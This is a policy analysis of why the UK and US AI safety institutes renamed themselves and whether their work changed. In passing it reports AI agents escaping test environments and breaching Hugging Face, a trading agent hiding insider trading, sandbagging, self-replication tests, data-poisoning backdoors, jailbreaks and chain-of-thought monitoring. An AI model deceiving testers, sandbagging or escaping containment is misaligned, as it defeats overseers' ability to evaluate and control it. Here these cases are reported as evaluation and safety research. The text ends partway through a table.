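Officials who choose a name for tactical reasons do not control how others use it later. According to MeriTalk, Kratsios said at the January 2026 hearing that the centre should focus on what NIST is really good at, meaning standards. If officials had put "Standards" in the name only as cover, a senior White House adviser was now treating standards as the centre's actual job, and staff who tested whether models could help with weapons might have to justify their work. However, Kratsios had argued for a return to standards across NIST, so he might have said the same whatever the centre was called.

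Legislation could make the effect permanent. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to write the centre into law under another new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 (Roll Call, 2026). Obernolte, who sponsored this bill too, wants the centre to have a long-term mission that survives changes of administration. Leaving "safety" out of the name will do little harm if the final law lists safety research among the centre's duties, as the 2024 bill did. If the law mentions only security and innovation, a future director will find it harder to defend research on accidents.

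A related body at NIST may already have changed its goals as well as its name. The AI Safety Consortium, a group of outside organisations that helps NIST develop AI guidelines, became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026. According to The National (2026), NIST said the new name reflected "newly expanded goals", which include AI innovation and adoption. The change came almost a year after the centre itself dropped the word "safety", which is consistent with a name first used as cover gradually becoming policy. It is also consistent with the simpler explanation that priorities had changed from the start. However, the consortium's six task groups all deal with measurement and evaluation, so its goals may have changed more than its work.

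Changes of government add to the risk, because an informal understanding between a minister and a director can disappear when either leaves. Britain has had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, since July 2026. If the previous government privately meant "security" to cover everything the institute already did, its successors may not know that. Kyle's letter to Parliament offers some protection, because in it he said publicly that the institute should study risks from the models themselves.

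### The problem of motive

Officials seldom record why they chose a name, and those who chose one to hide their motives have a particular reason not to. Their denials don't help either, because a government would deny giving way to Washington whether or not it had done so. Downing Street told the BBC that its refusal to sign the Paris declaration "isn't about the US", and eWeek also reported that Britain denied aligning itself with Washington.

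The closest thing to documentary evidence for this view is a draft press release from May 2025 that still had "safety" in the American centre's name. The late removal suggests that the word itself was the problem, but if everyone in the administration had found it intolerable since February, it is odd that it was still in the draft.

Without direct evidence of motive, the reassurance view can become impossible to refute. Its supporters could say that the new name succeeded as cover if the work continues, or that it began as cover but later constrained the work if the work changes. The view is testable only if it rules out some possible outcome.

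### What this view predicts

If the new names were meant only to reassure sceptical governments, teams should keep their staff and budgets in the year after each renaming. They should also continue testing for problems that "safety" covers and "security" does not, such as AI systems that deceive their overseers. Large cuts to this research soon after a renaming would be strong evidence against this view.

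The bodies' work would have continued whether the new names were meant to reassure sceptical governments or were simply more accurate, so continuity alone does not show which explanation is right. The timing and pattern of the renamings are better evidence. A more accurate name would have suited the British institute just as well in early 2024, when the White House had its own safety institute. If the new names were meant to reassure the Trump administration, they should appear only after Trump's election, and mainly at bodies that depend on American goodwill. Bodies that answer to other audiences should keep "safety". Staff at the renamed bodies should still use the word where politicians rarely look, such as in technical papers and job advertisements.

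Washington's reaction is evidence of whether the new names reassured it, not of whether they were chosen to do so. If they did reassure it, the American centre should have received steadier funding, and Washington should have cooperated more closely with the British institute and the network. In the longer term, if the bodies dropped "safety" only under pressure, at least some of them should restore it under a future American government that does not object to the word.

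## The view that the new names describe the work more accurately

In a letter to Chi Onwurah on 24 February 2025, Peter Kyle wrote that the British institute's new name "better reflects" its focus on serious AI risks with security implications. He listed the use of AI to help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He added that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. In his written statement to Parliament the same day, he went further, saying that the team had "always focussed on" these priorities.

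The word "always" is too strong, though Kyle was right about most of the original plan. In SC UK's *More Than a Name*, a government spokesperson said the mandate was "now crystal clear" and spoke of a "renewed focus", which suggests that something had changed. The founding plan, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), named four areas for early tests: abilities that could help attackers, the strength of safeguards, loss of human control, and "societal impacts". Kyle's 2025 account covers the first three. He ruled out roughly what the plan listed under the fourth: biased outputs, systemic discrimination, invasion of privacy and damage to democracy.

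### What people heard in "safety"

"Safety" was a confusing label from the start, so the case for the new names does not rest only on Kyle's account. In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its introduction to the Bletchley summit, the British government acknowledged that AI safety had no universally agreed definition. It suggested "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI", whether those harms were deliberate or accidental, and whether they affected one person or the whole world. That definition covered every kind of harm, but the government limited the summit to two kinds, misuse and loss of control, and left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other processes.

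The day before the British institute opened, Vice-President Kamala Harris used "safety" in its widest sense. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she said that AI safety had to address the "full spectrum" of risk, including an elderly man losing his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and a father being wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She announced the American institute in the same speech, but gave it the much narrower job of creating standards for testing models. Her examples could reasonably have led listeners to expect the institute to have a broader role.

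Researchers have not agreed on what "AI safety" means either. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes three competing ideas of the field. The broadest includes any research that aims to reduce harm from AI. Many researchers in practice use the term only for work on preventing catastrophes caused by future systems, and others treat the field as a branch of safety engineering that shares its methods. The broad use remains common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, covers effects on the labour market as well as cyberattacks, unreliable systems and loss of control.

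"Evaluation" also describes the institute's work better than "safety" does, because "safety" suggests a verdict. People who hear that a safety body has tested a car or a toy tend to assume that it passed. The British government said in 2023 that the institute would not designate any system as "safe" and that its evaluations were not pass/fail tests.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that the term is confused but want to keep it in its broadest sense. They argue that the boundaries of a field affect which research gets priority and which experts politicians consult, so a narrow definition can mean that no one speaks up about real harms. This is a good argument about a field that thousands of researchers share, but it is weaker for a single institute, which has to choose which harms to work on and can use its name to tell outsiders something about that choice.

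Another argument for separating the subjects is political. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, a newsletter published on the day of the British announcement, argued that combining AI ethics with safety had made catastrophic risks harder to tackle, because Republicans would reject the whole package over one part of it. It welcomed the new name as a return to catastrophic risks, but also described the renaming as primarily an attempt to please Trump. A name can be both more accurate and politically convenient, so evidence for one explanation is not always evidence against the other.

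### A poisoner, a house hunter and an escaped model

Three hypothetical cases show how well the names fit. In the first, a model helps someone make a poison. In the second, a model recommending houses steers buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods according to the buyers' race. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights group, says in its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that it examined several language models for this kind of bias. In the third, a model acts against its instructions although no attacker is involved. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

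| Case | "Safety" (British definition, 2023) | "Security" (British definition, 2023) | "Security" (Kyle, 2025) | "Measurement" and "evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model helps a poisoner | Yes | Only if someone attacks the AI system itself | Yes | Not specified |
| Model steers house buyers by race | Yes | No | No | Not specified |
| Model escapes its test environment | Yes | No | Yes | Not specified |

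As the column for the 2023 definition of "security" shows, most of the work Kyle listed in his letter is safety work under that definition. The founding plan defined AI security as protecting AI systems from malicious actors who might disrupt, damage or steal them, so a poisoner who asks a model for advice is a safety problem. The new name is accurate only if "security" means national security and protection from crime, which is clearly how Kyle used it.

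It is harder to decide whether even that sense covers the escaped model. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define safety more narrowly than the British government did, as protection only from unintended harm, and leave deliberate attacks to security. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and the receiver can repeat the calculation to check whether noise has corrupted the message. A checksum does not stop an attacker, who can change the message and attach a new checksum to match. The sender needs a code that depends on a secret key to detect such changes.

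Lin and colleagues put systems with misaligned objectives under safety, which would include the escaped model, since nobody intended the harm. But unlike random noise, a model pursuing a goal can look for ways around a control, as the eavesdropper does. The people guarding against it therefore need methods designed for adversaries. The engineers whose platform it breaks into also face much the same emergency as they would with a human intruder. These practical similarities are the best reason to count loss of control as a security problem.

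The institute's leaders counted loss of control as a security concern. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that "it's not just bad actors" who might use AI to threaten security, according to Transformer.

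This wider meaning of "security" still leaves out failures in which the system does not work around anyone's defences. One example, from Lin and colleagues, is a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data. If "security" covered such failures too, the word would be as vague as "safety" was.

Not every informed reader understood the wider meaning, either. On the day of the announcement, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) interpreted the new focus as harms with a clear perpetrator. It compared this to ignoring the safety of an aeroplane and worrying only about who the pilot is. Transformer drew nearly the opposite conclusion the same day. According to its page on the government website, the institute's current mission is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". That mission is wider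 than the name suggests, since it would include the chatbot's bad advice.

### When two laboratories get different scores

The network's new name, which puts measurement first, avoids this dispute by describing a method. Measurement science adds to running tests, most clearly when the same model gets different scores in two places.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran into this with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out through a computer's command line. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the company reports that its scores did not match the official leaderboard. This was because Anthropic's set-up shut down a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended memory, while the leaderboard's set-up allowed brief excesses.

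Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six resource limits, from strict enforcement to none. The score was six percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement. Up to about three times the recommended allowance, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes, and the change in scores was small enough to be chance. Beyond that, the model began to solve tasks it had previously failed, because it had room to install large software packages and try more demanding approaches. Strict limits favoured economical programming, so the two ends of the range were in effect different tests. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps of less than three points unless the set-ups are known to match.

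Other parts of the set-up can matter more. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, shifted scores on a well-known programming test by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. With open models, the hosting company also affects the result, and some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers. This is a particular problem for governments comparing American and Chinese models, since many Chinese models are open and run on other companies' servers.

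Two laboratories with identical equipment may still get different results by chance. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 runs of one 95-task test in the same configuration, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. The agent behaved differently from run to run, and the AI model that graded it wrote new marking criteria each time.

There is a further uncertainty about what the score represents. In NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work on the statistics of AI tests, the agency separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions that might have been asked. Take GPQA-Diamond, a science test with 198 questions, and a model that answers 75% of them correctly in a single run. If the questions are a random sample of a wider set, the standard error, a measure of how far the score is likely to be off, is

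$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{198}} \approx 0.031$$

or about three percentage points. The usual 95% range is roughly twice that on either side, from 69% to 81%. A rival that scores 78% may be no better at science of this kind.

In tests of dangerous abilities, the worst errors may be those that make a model look safer than it is. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) found official records in which a model had scored zero because its answers were blank, while local reruns produced real answers and low but non-zero scores. On a test of whether a model can help with weapons, blank answers scored as zero would make the model look harmless.

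Even a repeatable score may not measure what its users think. Keller, Steed and Bergman warn in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the American centre, that a test of "mathematical reasoning" may only show accuracy on a set of maths problems, and that many evaluations lack a precise statement of what was measured. Good practice is still so unsettled that the American centre put out draft guidance for comment in early 2026, and the network published its own *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) in July. "Measurement" therefore fairly describes a large and unfinished part of the work.

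### Languages with one word for both

The change from "safety" to "security" is hard to convey in many languages besides Chinese. Spiekermann points out that most languages use one word for both, such as German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad*, Portuguese *segurança* and Swedish *säkerhet*. In German, a seat belt is a *Sicherheitsgurt* and the United Nations Security Council is the *Sicherheitsrat*.

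The Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that the double meaning of *anquan* often blurs the line between types of extreme risk in Chinese discussions of AI. The ambiguity can also mislead foreign readers. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against assuming that Chinese and Western views of AI safety are converging. It cites a December 2024 pledge on AI *anquan* by companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei as a case of "imagined convergence".

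Speakers of these languages can still make the distinction by adding a word. German engineers call protection against malfunctions *funktionale Sicherheit* and protection against hackers *IT-Sicherheit*. But changing one English word was a poor way to tell partners abroad what the British institute did, and Kyle's list of harms was much more informative. "Measurement" and "evaluation" largely avoid the problem, which is useful for a network whose members work in several languages. France's institute has both *évaluation* and *sécurité* in its name.

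### Who chooses what to measure

The main objection to a name like "measurement" is that it can make the choice of which harms to measure look purely technical.

NFHA and 17 other organisations made this point to NIST on 31 March 2026, in their comments on the draft that NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NFHA had tried the draft on its housing case and concluded that the highest-stakes decisions came at the start, in defining what to measure and why. If nobody asks at that stage whether a model steers buyers by race, even a careful, repeatable test will miss it. The groups wanted NIST to treat discriminatory outputs as a type of worst-case behaviour that evaluators must check for wherever civil rights law applies.

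The groups praised the draft and wanted more tests, especially in housing, lending and criminal justice. They also called CAISI the "Center for AI Safety and Innovation", although the government had removed "Safety" from the name nine months earlier.

Keller and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They write that AI evaluations usually involve little public input, and they list how to include it as an open question. Their examples, though, show that measurement always serves some purpose. They mention robust tests for cybersecurity and biosecurity, ask how to measure AI's effect on productivity, and present the effort as a way to speed up American innovation. They don't mention racial steering in housing, though it could fit within the same science.

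The groups also asked NIST to recommend what to do when an evaluation finds harm or shows that a system is unfit for its purpose. A test result does not oblige anyone to act, and a name that mentions only testing gives no reason to expect that anyone will. But the British institute had no power to stop a release even when it was called a safety institute. Its old name may have encouraged people to expect protection it could not provide, which is a reason to prefer the new one, but the old name also gave them a reason to ask ministers for that protection.

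## Whether the British institute's work changed after it became the AI Security Institute

In a UK government press release on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". The government said in the same release that national security and protection from crime would become "founding principles" of its approach to AI "from today", and called the institute "revitalised". Ian Hogarth, the chair, said the focus had been on security "from the start". The release supports continuity about as well as it supports a new beginning, so its specific commitments are more useful than its descriptions of the institute for judging whether the work changed.

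The criminal misuse team shared with the Home Office would study, among other things, how to stop abusers using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research arm, to assess the risks of frontier AI, and would also work with the National Cyber Security Centre. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

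That exclusion is narrower than some commentary suggested, with no mention of misinformation, manipulation of opinion or jobs. Kyle also promised protection from people who would use AI against Britain's "democratic values", which gave staff a reason to keep studying political persuasion. A separate government unit made the agreement with Anthropic, included in the same release, on using AI in public services.

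Ten months later the institute's director described the change differently, writing in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name" (Beaumont, 2025). He and Kyle may both be right, since a remit can narrow formally while staff continue the same work, but neither statement shows whether the work changed.

| Record | Before 14 February 2025 | After |
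|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Misuse, safeguards, loss of control, societal impacts | Misuse (now including crime), safeguards, loss of control, some societal risks; no focus on bias or freedom of speech |
| Technical staff | More than 30 (May 2024) | More than 100 (2025–26) |
| Funding | £100 million to start the taskforce in 2023 | £66 million in 2025–26, then a planned £60 million a year; £120 million more announced in October 2026 |
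| Tests | First published results, on 5 models (May 2024) | More than 30 models tested in all (December 2025) |
| Partners | AI companies, the American centre, intelligence officials | The same kinds of partner, plus the Home Office team and Dstl |

### What it did as a safety institute

In February 2024 the institute published early findings as wide-ranging as its founding plan. It found, for example, that AI image generators were biased and that a simulated share-trading agent traded on inside information and then hid that it had done so.

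Its model tests soon became narrower. In May 2024 the institute published results for five unnamed language models. It had tested the models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, skill at cyberattacks, ability to carry out long tasks as agents, and how easily users could get round their safeguards. It reported no tests for bias. At the end of the year the institute and the American centre published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. These covered biology, cyberattacks and software development, but again not bias.

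Tests for bias had dropped out of the institute's main published results about nine months before ministers ruled the subject out. This is the best evidence that the new name reflected a choice already made. The government's claim that bias had "never been" a priority goes too far, given the founding plan and the February 2024 findings, but it fairly describes the tests from May 2024 onwards.

The institute's grants still covered a wider range of topics than its tests. In May 2024 the government announced £8.5 million for research on "systemic AI safety", which meant protecting the society in which AI systems operate as well as the systems themselves. When applications opened that October, the announcement mentioned deepfakes and misinformation as well as cyberattacks. An outside researcher could still reasonably have seen the institute as a funder of work on social harms.

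Intelligence officials were also involved before the institute was set up, so the partnerships of February 2025 extended an existing relationship. The advisory board of the taskforce that preceded the institute included a deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

### People and money

The institute's technical staff roughly tripled in two years. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reported that the institute had more than 100 technical staff in the year to March 2026. It also called the institute the world's leading government capability for "AI safety and security research" (DSIT, 2026). This growth makes it unlikely that the renaming was a way of scaling back the institute. The department's accounts do not show which teams grew, because they give only one total for all of them.

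Its leaders have come from both security and general AI policy. Beaumont, who became director in 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ. By November 2026 the directors were Nate Burnikell and Henry de Zoete, who had advised Rishi Sunak on AI when Sunak founded the institute.

The institute also lost its full-time chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who had played a leading part in building its research programme and was also the prime minister's AI adviser. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 23 September, announced that she would leave both full-time roles at the end of the month for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Her new title mentions only security, but the announcement describes her work as "AI safety and security" throughout. Because the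 change is so recent and she made it for personal reasons, it does not count as evidence of a new direction.

Funding was less steady than staffing. The founding plan promised to repeat the 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the government set aside £240 million in the June 2025 spending review. DSIT's research spending plans divide this into £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30, after £66 million in 2025–26. The budget was therefore cut by 9% in cash terms and then frozen, so inflation would reduce its real value. If the government thought it had just acquired an important new security agency, it might have been expected to spend more.

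In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, equal to two years of its planned budget, for testing, research and the development of technical standards. By then AI agents had broken out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems. The increase was probably more a response to these incidents than a result of the institute's renaming twenty months earlier.

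The same package contained £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for AI-assisted cyber defence and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The institute's funding made up about 29% of the total for these three items and its own. Much of the operational security work that its name might suggest went to new bodies or programmes, while the institute received money to continue testing models and studying their risks.

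### The security work

The institute's published work matches its new name best on cyberattacks. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes the institute's first public analysis of trends, published on 18 December 2025 and based on tests of over 30 models since November 2023. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to DIGIT. In 2025 a model completed an expert-level task, one that might need ten years' experience, for the first time.

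The institute also measured the longest cyber tasks that models could complete unaided, with length defined as the time a person would need. For some tasks, this length was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, it would grow from one hour to eight in two years.

These figures are some evidence of continuity as well as progress. Fifteen of the roughly twenty-five months covered by the Trends Report came before the renaming, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents the whole period as one programme covering cyber, chemistry and biology. The curve alone does not prove that staff were running the same tests in 2023, because they could have tested old models later. The results published in May 2024 show that they were at least working on the same subjects.

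In 2026 the AI Security Institute studied how long defenders have before dangerous cyber abilities become freely available. Developers of closed models can block users who ask for help with an attack, but anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The institute reports on its website that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This is security research in the ordinary sense, since governments and companies would mainly use it to judge how quickly they need to repair their systems.

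Other projects dealt with deliberate attackers. The institute worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to look for ways around the companies' protections against biological misuse and found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Beaumont. Some were universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any harmful request. In a large competition held with the company Grey Swan, people attacked AI agents and found 62,000 vulnerabilities. A study with Anthropic examined data poisoning, where an attacker plants text in a model's training material so that a trigger phrase later makes the model misbehave. As few as 250 planted documents were enough, even for the largest model tested.

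The criminal misuse team is harder to assess. It was the most specific new commitment in the February announcement, yet Beaumont does not single it out among his ten achievements of the year. He describes exercises and briefings with national security partners but does not mention Dstl by name. The commitments are well documented but their results are not, and work on child abuse images and with defence scientists may well be secret or unsuitable for a blog post.

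### The work that "security" would not predict

After the renaming, the institute expanded its work on systems that misbehave without an attacker. In 2025 it built a set of tests for early signs of self-replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. The Trends Report put the success rate on such tasks at about 5% for models from 2023 and about 60% for the best models of 2025. These were simplified tasks in controlled conditions, and they are much easier than spreading across the internet undetected.

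Staff also experimented with ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test so that its testers underestimate it. Sandbagging would make every other dangerous-capability test unreliable, so it matters to evaluators whatever the institute is called. It also resembles the kind of deception that safety researchers worried about long before governments took an interest.

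The largest commitment was the Alignment Project, which the institute launched in July 2025. Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The project began with £15 million and offered computing time and grants of up to £1 million. Its backers included Canada's AI safety institute, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud-computing division. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, with new money from OpenAI and others, and the first round supported 60 projects in eight countries.

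The £27 million Alignment Project is large compared with the institute's other grants. The Challenge Fund had £5 million and offered up to £200,000 per project. Although the UK government presented that fund as support for AI security research, its remit included protecting critical systems "from failure" as well as from misuse. Partners supplied part of the Alignment Project's money, so its total cannot be compared directly with the institute's annual budget. However, the project shows that the institute could still persuade companies and a foreign government to fund safety research five months after it removed "safety" from its name.

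The institute's May 2025 research agenda had already pointed this way. techUK (2025) described it as covering meaningful human control of AI systems, including risks from models' "autonomous behaviors". In late 2025, the institute expanded a partnership with Google DeepMind that includes research on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. An overseer reading that reasoning may catch a plan to cheat before the model carries it out.

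Research on loss of control therefore grew under the new name, as Kyle's letter to Parliament had allowed. More capable models would have made this research more urgent under any name, so the growth cannot be credited to Kyle alone. But the growth is good evidence that staff did not feel bound by the dictionary definition of "security".

### Persuasion, loneliness and bias

Some of the institute's research on the social effects of AI continued. The clearest example is a paper on political persuasion, published in *Science* in December 2025, which Beaumont called the institute's first in the journal. Researchers asked almost 77,000 British adults how far they agreed with a political statement before and after they talked with a chatbot that argued for it. They used 19 language models and 707 political issues, so the results did not depend on one topic or one company's product.

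A model's training and instructions affected its persuasiveness more than its size or whether it tailored its arguments to the person. Models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, but the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A campaign, company or foreign state might not need the most advanced model to use these methods.

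This study is hard to classify as either safety or security work, since it applies equally to a hostile state's chatbot and to a popular one that misleads voters because its developer trained it to be convincing. The researchers released a first version in July 2025, and a project of that size takes time to plan, so some of the work may predate the renaming. But the institute completed and published it afterwards, and counted it among the year's main achievements.

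The Trends Report moved further from security by covering people's emotional use of AI. In the institute's survey, about a third of British adults had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the previous year. The Google DeepMind partnership also covers AI's effect on the economy and "socio-affective alignment", which concerns how AI systems affect users' feelings and relationships. A laboratory devoted strictly to national security would be unlikely to choose either subject.

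Bias, by contrast, is absent from Beaumont's review, and no minister appears to have reversed its exclusion. Nineteen months after Birtwistle raised the question of who would take on the work, it still had no clear answer. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that the government had taken important steps to reduce some risks, "especially around national security", but that discrimination remained a serious danger. It gave the example of systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. It also found that many regulators had partial responsibilities and no single body coordinated them.

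The critics were therefore right about bias, although the institute had largely stopped testing for it before the announcement. They were wrong if they expected the institute to abandon everything outside crime and national security. Judging by the studies published since then, the change from "societal impacts" to "societal resilience" that Rachovitsa noticed was partly a relabelling. The institute continued its work on persuasion and emotional dependence under the new heading, but not its work on unequal treatment.

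### The directors' letter

On 29 November 2026 the institute gave its most prominent warning so far, on a subject that its name covers only loosely. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) discusses AI companies that now use AI to build their next models. Burnham read two passages from it to a parliamentary committee the next day (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors were unsure whether AI might eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement. They believed, though "highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

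They also wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is no reliable evidence they will work for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The letter is about controlling AI systems and the methods for keeping them safe, and no part of its argument depends on there being an attacker.

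When he presented the letter, Burnham said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He then set out four principles for an international agreement: human control, openness from developers, independent checks on how they manage risk, and the use of AI for public benefit. He also credited Rishi Sunak with founding "the AI Security Institute". Sunak had called it the AI Safety Institute, and the slip suggests that the distinction now matters little to the government that relies on the institute.

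The letter shows that, 21 months after the renaming, the institute's leaders still raised loss of control with the prime minister, and that he repeated their warning in public. It is not evidence of what Kyle's department intended, because so much time had passed and the prime minister had changed since the renaming.

### A research body without legal powers

The institute still has no legal power to demand access to a model or delay its release. In the autumn of 2026, it lost access to new models for 17 days after the White House asked developers to let American agencies test them first, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the institute had resumed testing by 12 October, including tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

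Parliament's concern had been growing since the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Replying to a different committee later that month, Narayan (2026) wrote only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

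On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) made the most detailed case for new powers. It called the institute's work "invaluable" but identified ten gaps around it. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident, and it does not settle what happens when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. If the institute finds that a model can break out of its test environment and the developer considers its own fix adequate, the institute can tell ministers, but neither has a dedicated power to stop the release. The committee wanted the government to close that gap too.

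The argument for leaving the institute as it is rests on trust. Companies may share an unreleased model more readily with researchers than with an inspector who could block its release, and scientists may prefer research to enforcement. The committee itself acknowledges how much voluntary cooperation has achieved. A possible compromise is to give the powers to a regulator and have the institute advise it, though companies might then be about as wary of the institute.

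Cavanaugh and Camilleri would also broaden the institute's role by having it help British firms that check AI systems for customers. They believe this would exceed its "current remit as a security research body" and would need a political decision. They advise against making it a research funder, though it already funds research through the Alignment Project. The government has since given it a more practical security task. Muncaster reports that Narayan announced in October that the institute would work with the cyber centre and another department on ways to contain incidents caused by AI agents. The task, prompted by a run of real incidents, is the first sign that the institute is moving from studying emergencies to helping manage them.

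### Which explanation fits

The view that the new name was a more accurate description fits the model tests best, since cyberattacks, chemistry, biology and safeguards dominated the published results in 2024 and have done so since. That view fits the rest of the programme less well, because the old name would better suit the alignment grants, surveys of emotional dependence and a letter about self-improving AI. The AI Security Institute's website lists alignment and control among the solutions it works on.

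New priorities explain why the institute formally excluded bias and added a team on crime, both real but limited changes. They do not explain why research on manipulation continued or why research on loss of control grew. The published record clearly shows only one of the changes that would have confirmed this explanation, the removal of bias from the mandate, and the tests had already changed before that.

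The continuity in most of the work is equally consistent with the reassurance view and with the view that the new name is more accurate. DSIT's accounts and the Cabinet Office's announcement both use "safety" prominently, where foreign officials could read it, which is slight evidence against the reassurance view. A government still anxious about the word would probably have been more careful with it, though the government may have been anxious in February 2025 and relaxed later.

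Kyle's assurance was therefore mostly true. It would have been more accurate to say that the institute would keep its main tests, add work on crime, and not return to a subject it had already largely dropped. Nobody outside government can check the balance among teams. The published budgets have one line for the whole institute, and DSIT's accounts do not list it separately in their main table of spending. The institute appears in the accounts under "technology you can trust", and the only indicator for that heading is the share of adults who encounter potentially harmful content online. If the number of people studying social effects fell from ten to three while the cyber team grew from ten to forty, the published papers might look much as they do now.

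## Whether the American centre's work changed across its two renamings

Howard Lutnick published a list of duties when he renamed the American centre in June 2025, so its old and new mandates are easier to compare than the British institute's. About half of the duties were new. The most disruptive changes to the centre's work came a year later, when officials halted its public reports on AI models but kept its name. The second renaming, in autumn 2026, changed little except the vocabulary.

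### The US AI Safety Institute, 2023–2025

Elizabeth Kelly, a former economic adviser in Biden's White House, led the centre from February 2024 to February 2025. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the centre access to their models, and by the end of 2024 it and the British institute had jointly tested one model from each company. NIST also reported draft guidance to help developers find and reduce their models' risks, and the launch of the network, which Gina Raimondo, Lutnick's predecessor, had announced in Seoul.

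The centre's joint tests with Britain covered subjects similar to those in the programme Lutnick later described, and security agencies had joined the centre's work before Trump took office.

In February 2025 the centre nearly lost the people who did this work. Staff at NIST were expecting 497 job cuts. Reacting to reports of the cuts before they happened, Jason Green-Lowe told Fortune that the country would lose the "eyes and ears" it needed to spot nuclear and biological risks from AI, for trivial savings, and Brad Carson called the cuts "a gift to China". The centre escaped the worst of them. The losses both men feared would have ended much of the testing, whatever the centre was called.

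Rachovitsa reported that in those months NIST also removed safety and fairness terms from its agreements with outside scientists, while the centre was still called a safety institute. This fits the view that priorities changed before the name did. It is weaker evidence that the research itself changed, because a scientist can test a model for unfair treatment without listing "AI fairness" as a skill.

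### What Lutnick kept and what he added

Lutnick announced the name CAISI on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He also promised that AI systems would stay secure by national security standards, a combination that Carvão found somewhat contradictory. The statement also lists six duties, which are more informative than the complaint. The table compares them with the centre's earlier work and with the list now on the centre's NIST web page.

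| Duty in June 2025 | Origin | Wording in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
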